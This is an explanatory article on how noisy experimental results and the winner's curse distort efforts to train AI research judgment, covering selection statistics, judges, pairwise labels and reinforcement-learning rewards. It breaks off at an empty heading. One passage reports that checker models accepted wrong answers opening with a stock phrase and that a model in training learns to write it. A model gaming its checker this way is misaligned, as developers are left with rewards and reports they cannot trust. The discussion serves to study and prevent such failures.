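# The winner's curse in training research judgment on noisy experimental results

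## Research judgment, noisy results and the winner's curse

The winner's curse is the tendency of a result chosen as the best of several to overstate its true size. The top score in a batch reflects both merit and luck, so it tends to fall when someone runs the experiment again. Oil engineers named the effect, and statisticians have since found it in genetics and in the tests that internet companies run on new features. It now matters in practice in artificial intelligence because developers have begun to train AI systems on the measured results of machine-learning experiments, hoping the systems will learn which research ideas are promising.

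That skill, called research judgment or research taste, is the ability to tell, before running an experiment, which ideas are likely to work. Many authors use "taste" more broadly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark that compares AI models with human experts, also includes choosing problems and interpreting results, but excludes implementation, meaning writing, debugging and running code. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds choosing what to read.

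How good current models look depends on which of these a test measures. In TasteVal, the model under test only proposes experiments and reads the reports, while a separate, fixed model writes all the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached scores comparable to the experts' with less than half their computing time (a factor of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37). Zhong and colleagues measured how closely proposals that models wrote from the literature up to 2025 matched what researchers published in 2026, and the models reached only 18% of the human level. Of the two tests, only TasteVal bases its scores on how experiments came out, since proposals do well on the other by resembling what researchers chose to do, whether or not it worked.

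Developers want to train research judgment because ideas now take little effort to produce, while experiments still take a lot of computing. Zhong and colleagues had six language models write more than 90,000 proposals for one study. An attempt at a TasteVal task is allowed 40 hours on an H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre processors. Giving each proposal that much time would keep one H100 busy for about 410 years. Much of that time would be wasted because, as *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) notes, many promising ideas turn out not to work when someone carries them out. Jaffe and Sherburn accordingly treat taste as a multiplier on computing power. By their definition, a researcher who reaches an expert's score with half the computing has twice the expert's taste.

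Human researchers learn research judgment from years of seeing what worked. A language model could in principle learn it faster, from more papers and results than any person can read. One attraction of training on outcomes rather than reviewers' opinions is that whether one method beat another on a benchmark does not depend on which one a reviewer finds exciting.

### How results enter training

Experimental results can serve as labels for training a judge, a model that predicts or ranks how well research ideas will do. A developer collects pairs of ideas with known outcomes and trains the judge to pick the winner of each pair. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* used 6,000 such pairs from past research, and *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained smaller models on the same kind of winner label.

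Results can also decide what a search loop keeps. A proposer, the model that generates ideas or changes to try, suggests a new version of a program or an instruction, and the loop adopts it if it scores better than the current one. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, point out that otherwise dissimilar systems share this keep-if-better step, including prompt optimizers, agents that revise their own tools and searches that rewrite programs. The simplest version, greedy acceptance, keeps any change with a higher measured score, however small the gain. Even when the loop doesn't alter the proposer, the results affect everything that follows, because each new proposal starts from the last version kept. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a team of agents that all build on one shared program, so a mistaken promotion compounds by corrupting the baseline for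 every later comparison.

Finally, an experimental result can be the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts, each attempt gets a score, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A proposer trained this way would produce more ideas like those whose experiments scored well.

In a search loop, a lucky result leaves a useless change in one program, where somebody may find it and remove it. If the result is instead used to train a judge or reward a proposer, it slightly shifts the model's preferences, which is harder to trace.

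### True gain, measured gain and noise

The true gain of an idea is the average improvement it would show over unlimited repetitions of its experiment. Experimenters never observe the true gain, only the measured gain, which is the improvement in the runs they actually made. The measured gain equals the true gain plus noise, the part that would change if the experiment were repeated. Even a careful, honest experiment has noise in this sense.

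Much of the noise comes from training itself. A neural network typically starts from random weights and sees its training data in random order. A number called the seed fixes both, so the same code with a new seed yields a different network and a different score. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examined the logs of AI agents that took part in the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest in training a small language model faster. Rerunning one unchanged configuration moved the loss, the model's prediction error, by more than most changes to the configuration did. Of the results that the agents read as improvements, 16% beat the run's best so far according to the benchmark's own log, and 60% of the agents' follow-up experiments (194 of 324) built on a false win. Shi and colleagues attribute these false wins to the spread between reruns. Noise is probably not the only cause of such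 errors. On a chip-design benchmark in the same study, results that an agent called improvements were real improvements no more often than results it passed over without comment, so the agents may simply have misread them.

The test set adds noise of its own. A benchmark is a finite sample of questions, and another sample of equally hard questions would give a somewhat different score. Hu and Tang measured the effect of rewritten instructions on 600 questions each and still had a standard error (the typical size of the chance deviation) of 1.5 to 2 percentage points. This error shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many. Hu and Tang also tried a set of 16 questions, where changing one answer from wrong to right raises the score by more than six points.

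Results also depend on chance in the implementation. An idea such as "weight the rare examples more heavily" leaves dozens of decisions to the programmer, and two competent programs for it can score differently. *The Implementation Lottery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) is named after this variation. It counts as noise for anyone evaluating the idea rather than one program, and rerunning the same program with new seeds will not reveal it.

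Whether a given amount of noise matters depends on the size of the gains. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports four independent runs of the same AI agent on each of several scientific benchmarks. On one of them, ATAT, the agent improved on the baseline by 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 percent and then fell 0.3 percent short of it. On another, CheMixHub, the four gains lay between 10.7 and 12.4 percent. The scatter is of the same order in both cases, and on the second benchmark nobody would care about it. On the first, one run cannot settle whether there is a gain at all. (The agent started afresh each time, so the scatter includes differences in what it chose to try.)

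### From Galton's heights to the optimizer's curse

Francis Galton described regression to the mean, the statistical effect behind the winner's curse, in 1886. He compared the heights of grown children with those of their parents and found that tall parents had tall children, but that the children deviated from the average by only about two thirds as much. The same effect appears in anything that combines a lasting component with a temporary one. Pupils with the highest scores on one test tend to do a little worse on the next, and those with the lowest scores a little better, even if nobody has learned or forgotten anything. The effect is stronger the more the scores depend on luck. If luck plays no part, the top group's scores do not fall on the retest, and if every pupil guesses every answer, they fall to the average.

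The winner's curse is the effect of regression to the mean on someone who picks the extreme score and acts on it. In the early 1960s, the oil company Atlantic Refining won nearly every tract it bid for at a sale of drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico, which strained its budget for a couple of years, as its researcher Ed Capen recalled in AAPG Explorer's *Bidding Science Saved*. Capen, Bob Clapp and Bill Campbell published the explanation in 1971, in the article that introduced the term. When several companies estimate the oil under the same tract, their estimates may be right on average, but they vary, and the company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most. Companies therefore tend to win the tracts they have overvalued and lose those they have undervalued. This can happen even if no one is biased, and *On Competitive Bidding* later supported that point with a formal model.

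The bids varied widely. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, repeats the engineers' figures for a 1969 sale in Alaska, where the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. It is less certain whether the companies lost money overall. Thaler cites one analysis of Gulf leases that found an average loss and another that found profits, though in the second, 12 of 18 bidders would still have earned more by bidding lower. He therefore distinguishes two versions of the curse. The winner may lose money, or may only earn less than the estimate promised. The milder version is the one that applies to research, where a selected idea can be good and still fall short of the score that got it selected.

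General caution doesn't protect the winner either. In an experiment that Thaler recounts, business students bid for jars worth $8 each. Their guesses at the value averaged $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01. More competitors make the problem worse, and the three engineers said that a bidder who wins against 50 others should feel "ill."

The winner's curse also affects a single person who estimates the value of several options and picks the highest, even without an auction. In 1984, J. Richard Harrison and James March wrote about this kind of disappointment after decisions, and Smith and Winkler (2006) named it in decision analysis with their paper *The optimizer's curse*. They showed that even when every estimate is unbiased, a decision maker who selects on the estimates should expect the chosen option to turn out worse than its estimate. Their simplest illustration has three options.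 If all three are equally valuable, the one that looks best will on average be overestimated by 0.85 standard errors. Real differences between the options reduce this error, but slowly. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected figures in the original paper that a faulty simulation had made too small. When the true values are one standard error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard errors, not 0.22 as first published.

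In that same case, the best-looking option is the best 73% of the time. When all the estimates are equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the options, picking the highest is the right choice, but the optimizer's curse means that its estimate tends to be too high. This matters less to a manager who only wants to choose than to someone who records the score and trains a model on it.

The winner's curse also affects careful measurements. TasteVal's expert baseline is the best of at least two human attempts at each task. Because the best attempt is partly due to luck, the baseline probably overstates the experts' skill a little. If so, this bias makes the leading model's factor of 2.3 somewhat too low.

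Suppose a laboratory tries twenty equally good ideas, once each. Each idea improves accuracy by half a point on average, but a single run typically lands about a point above or below that. On average, the best of the twenty results will show a gain of some 2.4 points, while the worst will show a loss. The laboratory may find an explanation for the winner's success before running it again. On average, the rerun will show a gain of only half a point, as a rerun of any other idea would, even though the idea itself hasn't changed. The worst idea would likewise appear to improve if it were rerun.

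Someone who sees the rerun can change their mind, but a model in training may receive only the first set of scores, in which the winner has the favourable label or the highest reward. The model can't tell from the 2.4 alone that only half a point of it reflects merit. Experience doesn't reliably correct this kind of error either. Thaler describes a study in which 69 business students played a takeover game twenty times. Any positive bid in the game loses money on average, and the students learned the company's true value after every round, yet only five of them worked out that they should bid next to nothing. An AI system can learn from thousands of results, but it sees only measured gains and never the true ones, so it may learn what got lucky rather than what works.

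## How much the best of several noisy results overstates its gain

When all the ideas in a batch are equally good, the winner's whole lead is luck. Usually the ideas differ in quality, and part of the lead is real. A simple statistical model can estimate that part from the spread in quality and the noise in the experiments.

### The normal selection model

In this model, the true gains of the ideas follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Their average is μ, and their standard deviation, the typical distance from that average, is s. Each experiment adds noise that follows a bell curve of its own, with average zero and standard deviation e, and that has nothing to do with how good the idea is. The variance of the measured gains (the square of their standard deviation) is then s² + e². Reliability is the share of this variance that comes from real differences between ideas:

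h² = s² / (s² + e²)

If one idea measures a full point higher than another, its true gain is on average only h² points higher. This follows from ordinary regression. The slope of the line that best predicts true gains from measured gains is their covariance divided by the variance of the measured gains, and because the noise is unrelated to merit, the covariance is just s². An idea that measures m therefore has an expected true gain of

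μ + h²(m − μ)

The formula holds for the winner as it does for any other idea, because once you know μ, s, e and an idea's score, learning that it came top gives you no more information about it. Hu and Tang point out that the formula is the breeder's equation from genetics. A breeder who mates only the heaviest animals can expect the offspring to keep a fraction h² of their parents' weight advantage over the herd average, where h² is the heritability of weight.

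The size of the winner's lead depends on the number of ideas, K. Let κ_K be the average value of the largest of K draws from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces a table in which κ is 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. It is 1.87 for twenty draws and 2.51 for a hundred, so each further idea adds less than the one before. Textbooks often approximate κ by √(2 ln K), but this is much too high when K is small, giving 1.67 instead of 1.03 for four draws.

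The average lead of the winner over μ is then:

- as measured, κ_K √(s² + e²)
- in truth, κ_K s² / √(s² + e²)

The difference between them, κ_K e² / √(s² + e²), is the overstatement.

These sizes depend on the bell curves, but the direction of the error doesn't. Ben-Haim gives a short proof that assumes only that measurements are right on average. The winner's measured gain is at least as high as that of the truly best idea, and its true gain is no higher. So the winner's error, meaning its measured gain minus its true gain, is at least as high as the best idea's error. The best idea's error averages zero, so the winner's averages zero or more.

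### Twenty ideas, one run each

Suppose a laboratory tries twenty ideas whose true gains average zero, with a standard deviation of s = 0.5 percentage points. It runs each idea once, with noise of standard deviation e = 1.0. The reliability is 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2. The measured gains have a standard deviation of √1.25, or about 1.12 points, so the winner's measured gain averages 1.87 × 1.12 ≈ 2.09 points. Its true gain averages a fifth of that, about 0.42 points. Selecting the winner is still better than picking an idea at random, which would gain nothing on average, but the measured result overstates the winner's average gain by a factor of five.

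Now suppose the laboratory runs every idea with four seeds and averages the results. If all the noise changes with the seed, averaging halves it to 0.5, and the reliability rises to 0.5. The winner's measured gain falls to 1.32 points on average, but its true gain rises to 0.66. *What is the value of experimentation & measurement?* (2019) derives the same relation for an organization that keeps several top-ranked proposals instead of one, showing that their average true value rises as the noise in the estimates falls.

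Running twenty ideas with four seeds each takes eighty runs. The laboratory could instead run eighty ideas once each. The winner would then have a measured gain of 2.71 points and a true gain of 0.54. That true gain is larger than with twenty ideas run once and smaller than with twenty ideas run four times, but the measured gain is the largest of the three.

The average effect of the ideas also matters. If the twenty ideas made results worse by one point on average, with everything else unchanged, the winner would show a measured gain of about 1.09 points but a true loss of 0.58 points. The overstatement would still be 1.67 points, but it would make a loss look like a gain. A winner's true value lies between its score and the batch average, which may not be zero.

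Noise of one point is modest for a comparison on a benchmark. When two versions of a program answer the same n questions, only the questions that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference in their scores. Hu and Tang write the noise as e = √(v/n), where v is close to the share of such questions. In their experiments, v ran from about 0.03 to 0.2. With v = 0.1, the noise is one point for 1,000 questions and 7.9 points for 16. If the ideas still differ by only half a point, the reliability with 16 questions is 0.004, so practically all of the winner's lead is luck.

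### A wrong estimate and a wrong choice

A laboratory that trusts the top score may misjudge the size of the gain and may also pick the wrong idea. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) treats these as separate problems. It measures the loss from a wrong choice as regret, the true value of the best option minus the true value of the option chosen. Regret therefore depends only on which option is chosen, not on its estimated value.

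In the twenty-idea example, the truly best idea has a true gain of 1.87 × 0.5 ≈ 0.93 points on average. The laboratory gets 0.42 points by picking the top scorer, so its regret is 0.52 points (the figures are rounded). The overstatement is 1.67 points, more than three times as large. Berman and colleagues show that the overstatement equals the regret plus the amount by which the winning score exceeds the true gain of the best idea, which is 1.15 points here.

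| Runs per idea | Reliability | Winner's measured gain | Winner's true gain | Overstatement | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 2.09 | 0.42 | 1.67 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.32 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 1.04 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0 | 0 |

More runs reduce both the overstatement and the error of choosing the wrong option, but the two errors don't always rise and fall together. In Smith and Winkler's three-option case, the overstatement is greatest, at 0.85 standard errors, when the options are equally good and a wrong choice loses nothing. When the true values lie 0.4 standard errors apart, the overstatement is still 0.78 standard errors, although the chance of picking the best option has risen from a third to a half. At a separation of two standard errors, the overstatement is 0.21 standard errors and the choice is right 92% of the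 time, but a wrong choice is at least two standard errors worse than the best option.

In the twenty-idea example, μ and h² are the same for every idea, so a higher score always means a higher expected gain, and the top scorer is still the best choice. Shrinkage replaces each score with this expected gain, which corrects the numbers without changing the ranking. Berman and colleagues likewise found in simulations that raw scores gave the lowest regret whenever the treatments really differed.

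Even when the laboratory picks the right idea to consider, overstating its gain can lead to a bad decision about whether to adopt it. Berman and colleagues describe a "champion-challenger" test, in which a firm already has a well-tuned version and wants to know whether a new one is enough of an improvement to justify switching. If the winner of the twenty ideas makes a program slower, and the laboratory would accept that for a gain of at least one point, it will adopt the idea based on the measured gain of 2.09, even though the true gain of 0.42 is too small.

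### Errors that all candidates share

So far we have assumed that the noise in each measured gain is independent of the noise in the others. In practice, a laboratory usually compares all its candidates with one baseline, on one set of test questions. If the baseline happens to score a point too low, every candidate's gain looks a point larger than it is.

The average overstatement is smaller when the options' errors tend to coincide. In Smith and Winkler's example, which Ben-Haim reprints, two options are equally valuable, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the winner's estimate is too high 75% of the time, because this happens whenever at least one estimate is too high. If the errors always coincide, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the winner's estimate is right on average.

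Hu and Tang build this into the model by splitting e² into a part that all candidates share and a part specific to each. The shared part moves every score by the same amount, so it can't affect which candidate wins, and only the specific part belongs in the formulas for the winner's lead. In their experiments, the specific part made up roughly 44 to 60 percent of the noise variance, because rewrites of the same instruction resembled one another more than they resembled the original. If half of the noise variance in the twenty-idea example were shared, the winner would measure 1.62 points on average and be worth 0.54. The overstatement would fall from 1.67 to 1.08 points, and the choice would improve a little.

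The improvement is an average over many batches. Within a single batch, the shared error would typically be about 0.7 points in either direction, and comparing the candidates with one another would not reveal it. Running more seeds for the candidates doesn't help either if the laboratory keeps comparing them with the same baseline score. It has to rerun the baseline too, and use new questions if the shared error comes from the test set.

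The shared error also doesn't have to average zero. In a search loop, the baseline is an earlier winner, and its score is probably too high on the questions used to select it. Later candidates must beat this inflated score on the same questions. Unless they benefit from the same luck, their measured gains are too low. Hu and Tang call the possible consequence lock-in, where a version chosen partly by chance keeps out real improvements. Their formulas assume fresh questions for every decision and can't be used to estimate how strong lock-in is, so only experiments on loops that reuse questions can measure it.

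### Keeping whatever scores above zero

Many loops test one change at a time instead of picking the best of a batch. Greedy acceptance is still a form of selection, because it keeps a change only if its measured gain is above zero. Suppose a loop draws ideas like those in the twenty-idea example and tests each against an unchanged baseline. It will accept half of them. The accepted ideas have an average measured gain of 0.89 points and an average true gain of 0.18, so again only a fifth of the measured gain is real.

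The bias is worse if most changes do harm, as most rewrites after the first did in Hu and Tang's experiments. They work out the case of a change whose true effect is −e, where e is the typical size of the noise. The loop accepts this change only when the noise exceeds +e, which happens about 16% of the time. In those cases the noise averages 1.53e, so the accepted change appears to gain 0.53e when it really loses e. The error averages zero across all attempts, including rejected ones, so an auditor who checked the whole series of experiments would find nothing wrong with the measurements, even though those for accepted changes are biased.

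A loop that kept drawing such changes would make the program steadily worse, even though every accepted change looked like an improvement. After 100 attempts, each with fresh test data, it would have accepted about 16 harmful changes. Their measured gains would add up to roughly 8e, while the program would have lost about 16e. Testing several candidates at a time and taking the best would speed up the decline, because with more candidates, it is more likely that at least one passes by luck.

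This extra bias matters little in a batch like the twenty ideas, where the average true gain is zero. The best of the twenty scores is almost always positive, so requiring it to exceed zero excludes almost no batches, and the ordinary formula for the winner's overstatement still applies.

### When the top score marks the noisiest idea

The idea with the highest score is the best choice only if every idea has the same noise and the same prospects before the experiment. Labs often run some ideas with more seeds than others, which makes the noise unequal. Suppose idea A scores 2.0 points in a single run and idea B averages 1.0 point over four runs, with the noise and the spread of true gains as in the twenty-idea example. A's score has a reliability of 0.2, so its expected true gain is 0.4 points. B's score has a reliability of 0.5 and an expected true gain of 0.5 points, so B is the better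 choice even though its score is half as high.

True gains can also vary more for some kinds of ideas than for others. Small adjustments to a well-tuned program might have true gains with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and bolder changes 1.0 points, with both averaging zero. If each idea gets a single run, with noise of one standard deviation equal to one point, ranking by raw score would put a small adjustment that measures 2.0 above a bold change that measures 1.0, even though their expected true gains are 0.02 and 0.5 points.

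Computer scientists have studied the case of unequal noise as a problem of choosing one box from several. *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work which proved that opening the box with the largest estimate is not the best policy, and which proposed subtracting from each estimate a multiple of its noise before comparing them. *Regret Minimization with Noisy Observations* (2022) shows that even when all the estimates are right on average, the regret from picking the largest can exceed that of the best policy by any factor.

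Denrell and Liu (2012) argue in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* that the top performers among people and firms, too, may not be the most able. In one of their models, agents differ in skill and in how strongly an early success leads to further ones. Few agents are exceptionally skilled, but many are moderately skilled, and some of these get lucky early and build on that success. They take up so much of the very top of the ranking that agents just below it are more skilled on average. For Denrell and Liu, what matters is whether skill alone could have produced an extreme result or whether it took luck.

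The shape of the noise can have the same effect even if the noise is equally large for everyone. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulated 50 firms, each with a skill of 1 or 0 and an amount of luck drawn once, on entry. In every period, new firms replaced the worst-performing tenth. When luck was normally distributed, the share of skilled firms kept rising. When luck came from a distribution with very long tails, in which extreme values are far more common, the share rose at first and then fell back toward one half, and firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20.

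A calculation from the same set-up shows why. With normal luck, a new firm that performs at 2 has an 82% chance of being skilled, and one that performs at 10 is almost certainly skilled. With long-tailed luck, the chances are 71% at 2 and only 55% at 10. Any firm needs enormous luck to perform at 10, and when luck is long-tailed, one point of skill barely changes how likely that is.

Denrell and colleagues found that selection worked again, even with long tails, when they redrew the luck in every period. If a laboratory tests an idea only once, the luck in that score is like luck drawn on entry, because it counts in every later comparison. Rerunning the experiment with new seeds redraws some of that luck. But the largest errors in machine-learning experiments may well come from mistakes, such as faulty scoring code or test answers leaked into the training data, and these return whenever someone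 reruns the same code. A score far above the rest of its batch is therefore a reason to look for a mistake before calculating how much of the gain is real.

Long tails in the true gains have the opposite effect if they are on the positive side. When a few ideas are real breakthroughs and the noise is normal, an extreme score is more believable than the formula implies. Hu and Tang's candidates included occasional disasters, which widen the spread of true effects without making the leading candidates differ more from one another. In such cases the normal formula overestimated the reliability.

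Unequal noise can mislead people about who has good judgment, as well as about which ideas are good. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) shows that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. Someone who makes bold forecasts on little evidence will foresee more of the big successes than a careful forecaster will, but will be wrong more often about everything else.

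## How training turns lucky results into learned preferences

A model can learn either a sound or a false preference from the same noisy experiments, depending on which results the developer shows it and how training turns those results into labels or rewards.

### Learning from every result

Noise does the least harm to a judge that sees the result of every idea tried, good or bad, and learns to predict the measured gain from the idea's description. Training usually penalizes such a judge by the square of its error. If g is an idea's true gain, m its measured gain and f the judge's prediction, the average penalty is

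E[(m − f)²] = E[(g − f)²] + e²

where E means the average over ideas and e is the standard deviation of the noise. No prediction can reduce e², so the judge does best by coming as close to the true gain as the description allows. A lucky result pulls its predictions up, an unlucky one pulls them down, and over enough ideas these pulls cancel.

A judge may need results from many ideas to learn which kinds work better. In the twenty-idea example, single-run scores have a standard deviation of 1.12 points. If ideas about training data were truly 0.2 points better on average than ideas about network design, a judge would need about 250 results of each kind before the difference between the two averages reached twice its standard error. Testing more ideas helps more here than running each idea with more seeds. With a thousand runs, a laboratory can estimate the average gain of one kind of idea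 with a standard error of 0.035 points if it runs a thousand ideas once each, compared with 0.045 points if it runs 250 ideas four times each. A laboratory that wants a single winner may do better with fewer ideas and more seeds, so the data it collects for that purpose are not ideal for training a judge.

The errors also have to be independent. If a lab compares all its data ideas with one baseline run that scored too low, they all look better than they are, and the judge learns to overrate such ideas.

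With few results, a large neural network can memorize each measured gain, including the part due to luck. Training has its own winner's curse, because it picks the best-fitting judge from a vast number of possible ones, and whatever does best on a sample tends to do worse outside it. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) notes this link between the optimizer's curse and overfitting. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, review methods that offer a partial defence. Deep networks tend to fit the examples that follow a common pattern first and memorize the odd ones later, so these methods give less weight to examples that still fit badly, on the suspicion that their labels are wrong. This is risky for research ideas, because a real breakthrough would also fit badly.

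Even a good judge can mislead a laboratory that acts on the judge's highest prediction. Suppose a judge rates a hundred ideas whose true gains have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and its errors are independent and just as large. If the judge doesn't shrink its predictions to allow for these errors, the top-rated idea will have a predicted gain of 1.77 points on average but a true gain of 0.89. This gap arises without any lucky experiment, because choosing the highest prediction favors ideas that the judge overrated.

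*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows how bad this can get even when a model appears accurate, stable and calibrated. In its example, a treatment can take any strength from 0 to 1, and the past data come from strengths chosen at random. An analyst fits a straight line to the outcomes and recommends full strength, where the line is highest but the real outcome is zero. Evaluating the model on separate data doesn't prevent this, because the model does well on typical cases and fails at the extreme one the optimization picks. A judge trained on ordinary ideas faces the same problem when a proposer searches for the idea the judge rates highest.

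### Learning only from winners

Many research archives contain mostly successes, and a developer may also discard the failures and train a proposer to imitate what worked. Both kinds of selection remove results that would have cancelled out the lucky ones.

Suppose a laboratory tries a thousand ideas from each of two families, and every idea has a true gain of 0. The noise in the measured gain has a standard deviation of 0.5 points in the quiet family and 2 points in the noisy family, which might consist of changes that make training unstable. The laboratory keeps every idea with a measured gain above 1 point. About 23 quiet ideas (2.3%) and about 309 noisy ones (30.9%) pass, so 93% of the winners come from the noisy family. The noisy winners also have higher measured gains, averaging 2.3 points against 1.2 for the quiet winners.

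A proposer trained to imitate these winners will mostly suggest noisy ideas. If it reproduces the mix it saw, and the laboratory tests its suggestions and trains on the new winners, the noisy share rises to 99.5% in the second round, even though every idea is still worthless.

The preference can even favor worse ideas. If each quiet idea were worth half a point, about 16% of them would pass, and two thirds of the winners would still come from the noisy family, even though its ideas do nothing. Quiet ideas would need a true gain of 0.75 points to pass as often as the noisy ones. A stricter bar doesn't help when each idea gets one run. At 2 points, practically all the winners would be noisy.

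A learner that sees all two thousand measured gains avoids this problem, because the gains in both families average zero. But it needs the actual numbers. If the developer shows it every idea but replaces the scores with "passed" and "failed", it will correctly learn that noisy ideas pass far more often, and anyone who reads its prediction as a forecast of merit will make the same mistake as before.

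For decades, business books have drawn lessons from successful companies. *Good, great, or lucky?* (2010) describes the method as picking such companies, looking for patterns in their behaviour and turning the patterns into principles. The paper used a statistical model to compare companies' return on assets over time with that of their peers. Of 209 companies featured in nine such books, only 9 had done significantly better than their peers. Some of the other 200 may still have had a real advantage too modest to reach significance. But the books had also left out hundreds of companies for which the same analysis found at least suggestive evidence of a lasting advantage.

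### Learning from pairs

When a judge learns from pairs of ideas labelled with the winner, a label is wrong whenever luck reverses the order. If h is the square root of the reliability, the chance that a label names the truly better idea is

1/2 + arcsin(h)/π

The formula follows from the normal model. Across random pairs, the true and measured differences have correlation h, and the formula gives the probability that two normal variables with mean zero and that correlation have the same sign. In the twenty-idea example, comparing single runs identifies the better idea 65% of the time. This rises to 75% with four seeds per idea and 85% with sixteen.

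These figures are also ceilings on a judge's test score. A judge that always picked the better idea would agree with single-run labels only 65% of the time. A judge that agrees with 60% of them picks the truly better idea about 74% of the time, if its errors are unrelated to the noise in the labels. If a judge scores well above 65% on a large set of such pairs, the developer should check whether it is predicting the noise, perhaps because the training and test pairs share an experiment, or whether the reliability is higher than assumed.

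Noisy pairs do less harm as training data than their error rate suggests. Suppose two ideas are equally good, but one comes from a family with noisier results. Each wins half the time, so over many random pairs the judge learns no preference for either family. If one idea is truly better, it wins more than half the time, however unequal the noise. Wrong labels make the judge less confident and slow its learning, but with enough independent pairs it still learns the right order.

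When the noise is asymmetric, the idea that wins most comparisons may not have the higher average gain. Suppose idea A always gains 0.2 points, while idea B gains 5 points in one run out of ten and nothing in the others. B's average gain is 0.5 points, yet A wins 90% of the comparisons. Pairwise labels record only which idea won, so a judge trained on them learns to favour ideas that usually come out slightly ahead.

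A developer can also keep only the pairs whose scores differ widely. When two single-run scores differ by twice the standard deviation of such differences, or 3.2 points in the example, the label is right 84% of the time. Only about one random pair in 22 differs by at least that much. Twenty ideas form 190 pairs, so the developer would keep eight or nine on average, and most of those would involve the same few extreme scores. The full set of 190 labels isn't independent either, because the highest-scoring idea wins all 19 of its comparisons. If it scored highest by luck, the judge trains on 19 labels that all reflect the same lucky run.

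### Rewarding the average and rewarding the best

REINFORCE, the simplest form of reinforcement learning, changes the proposer after each attempt in the direction that would make the attempt more probable, by an amount proportional to the reward. If the reward is the true gain plus noise that averages zero, the noise does not affect the expected change. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves this and shows that the noise makes individual updates more erratic, so learning needs more attempts or more careful measurement of each.

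Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how much noise this kind of training can tolerate. They trained Qwen3 8B, an open-weight language model, to write short Python programs, using unit tests as the reward. With a fixed probability, they inverted every test result for a group of attempts at the same problem, so that good programs looked bad and bad ones looked good. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the model's later scores on correctly graded problems were within one point of the 89 reached with clean training. At 30% they were 2 points lower than with clean training, and at 40% and above they fell substantially. These estimates are rough, since the 95% interval at 20% runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

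An inverted group pushes the model as hard as a correct group would, but in the opposite direction. If a share p of groups is inverted, the average push is therefore 1 − 2p times the clean one. At p = 0.2, it is 60% of the clean push and still in the right direction. This calculation leaves out some adjustments that practical methods make, such as limiting the size of each update. It also relies on drawing the errors afresh every time a problem comes up, as Plesner and colleagues did, so that no program could be reliably overrated.

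Checker errors can do more harm when they depend on what the model writes. Cai and colleagues start with the harmless case, in which a checker wrongly accepts a fixed share ρ₀ of bad answers and wrongly rejects a fixed share ρ₁ of good ones. The average reward is then a shrunken and shifted version of the true reward, and good answers earn 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁ more than bad ones. With ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, good answers earn 0.8 on average and bad ones 0.1. But Cai and colleagues also cite cases in which language models used as checkers accepted 35 to 67 percent of wrong answers that opened with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. A model in training can learn to write the phrase, and more training strengthens the habit.

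A pass mark for research ideas creates the same kind of error. If the proposer earns a reward of 1 whenever an idea measures above 1 point, then ρ₀ is 2.3% for the quiet family and 30.9% for the noisy one, and the proposer learns to write noisy ideas. If the reward were the measured gain itself, both families would earn zero on average. Researchers disagree about whether such rewards can be corrected afterwards. Cai and colleagues report that their corrections, which assume fixed error rates, still helped when the rates varied. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested similar corrections on errors that depended on the question and found no significant improvement.

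Rewarding the best of several results directly rewards noise. Suppose the laboratory runs each idea with four seeds and rewards the proposer for the highest score. The average reward is then 0.51 points for ideas from the quiet family and 2.06 for ideas from the noisy family, though none of them improves anything. A quiet idea would need a true gain of about 1.5 points to receive the same average reward as a noisy one. Reporting the best of several checkpoints (copies of a network saved at different stages of training) has the same effect, but weaker, because successive checkpoints have similar scores.

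Some developers reward the maximum deliberately. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) studies training for the highest reward among K attempts, which suits a user who keeps the best of K attempts. Each attempt gets credit for the amount by which it is expected to beat the best of the others. *RSPO* (2025) calls its version of this training risk-seeking. When rewards are exact, taking risks makes sense, because a proposer with nine failures and one breakthrough is more useful than one with ten tiny gains. When rewards are noisy, the training rewards a wide spread of luck as much as a wide spread of true gains. With four attempts, the best reward averages 1.03 points both for ideas whose true gains vary by 1 point and for useless ideas with 1 point of noise.

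Rewarding the average result is also unsafe if the noise never changes. A fixed test set favours some ideas by chance, and each of these ideas gets the same undeserved bonus every time the laboratory tests it. The bonuses would average zero over many test sets, but the proposer trains on only one, so it can learn to prefer the ideas that test set happens to favour just as it learns to prefer real improvements. Rerunning the experiments with new seeds won't prevent this. Fixing the seed, as many laboratories do to make results reproducible, turns more of the noise into a permanent bonus.

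### Ideas dropped after one bad run

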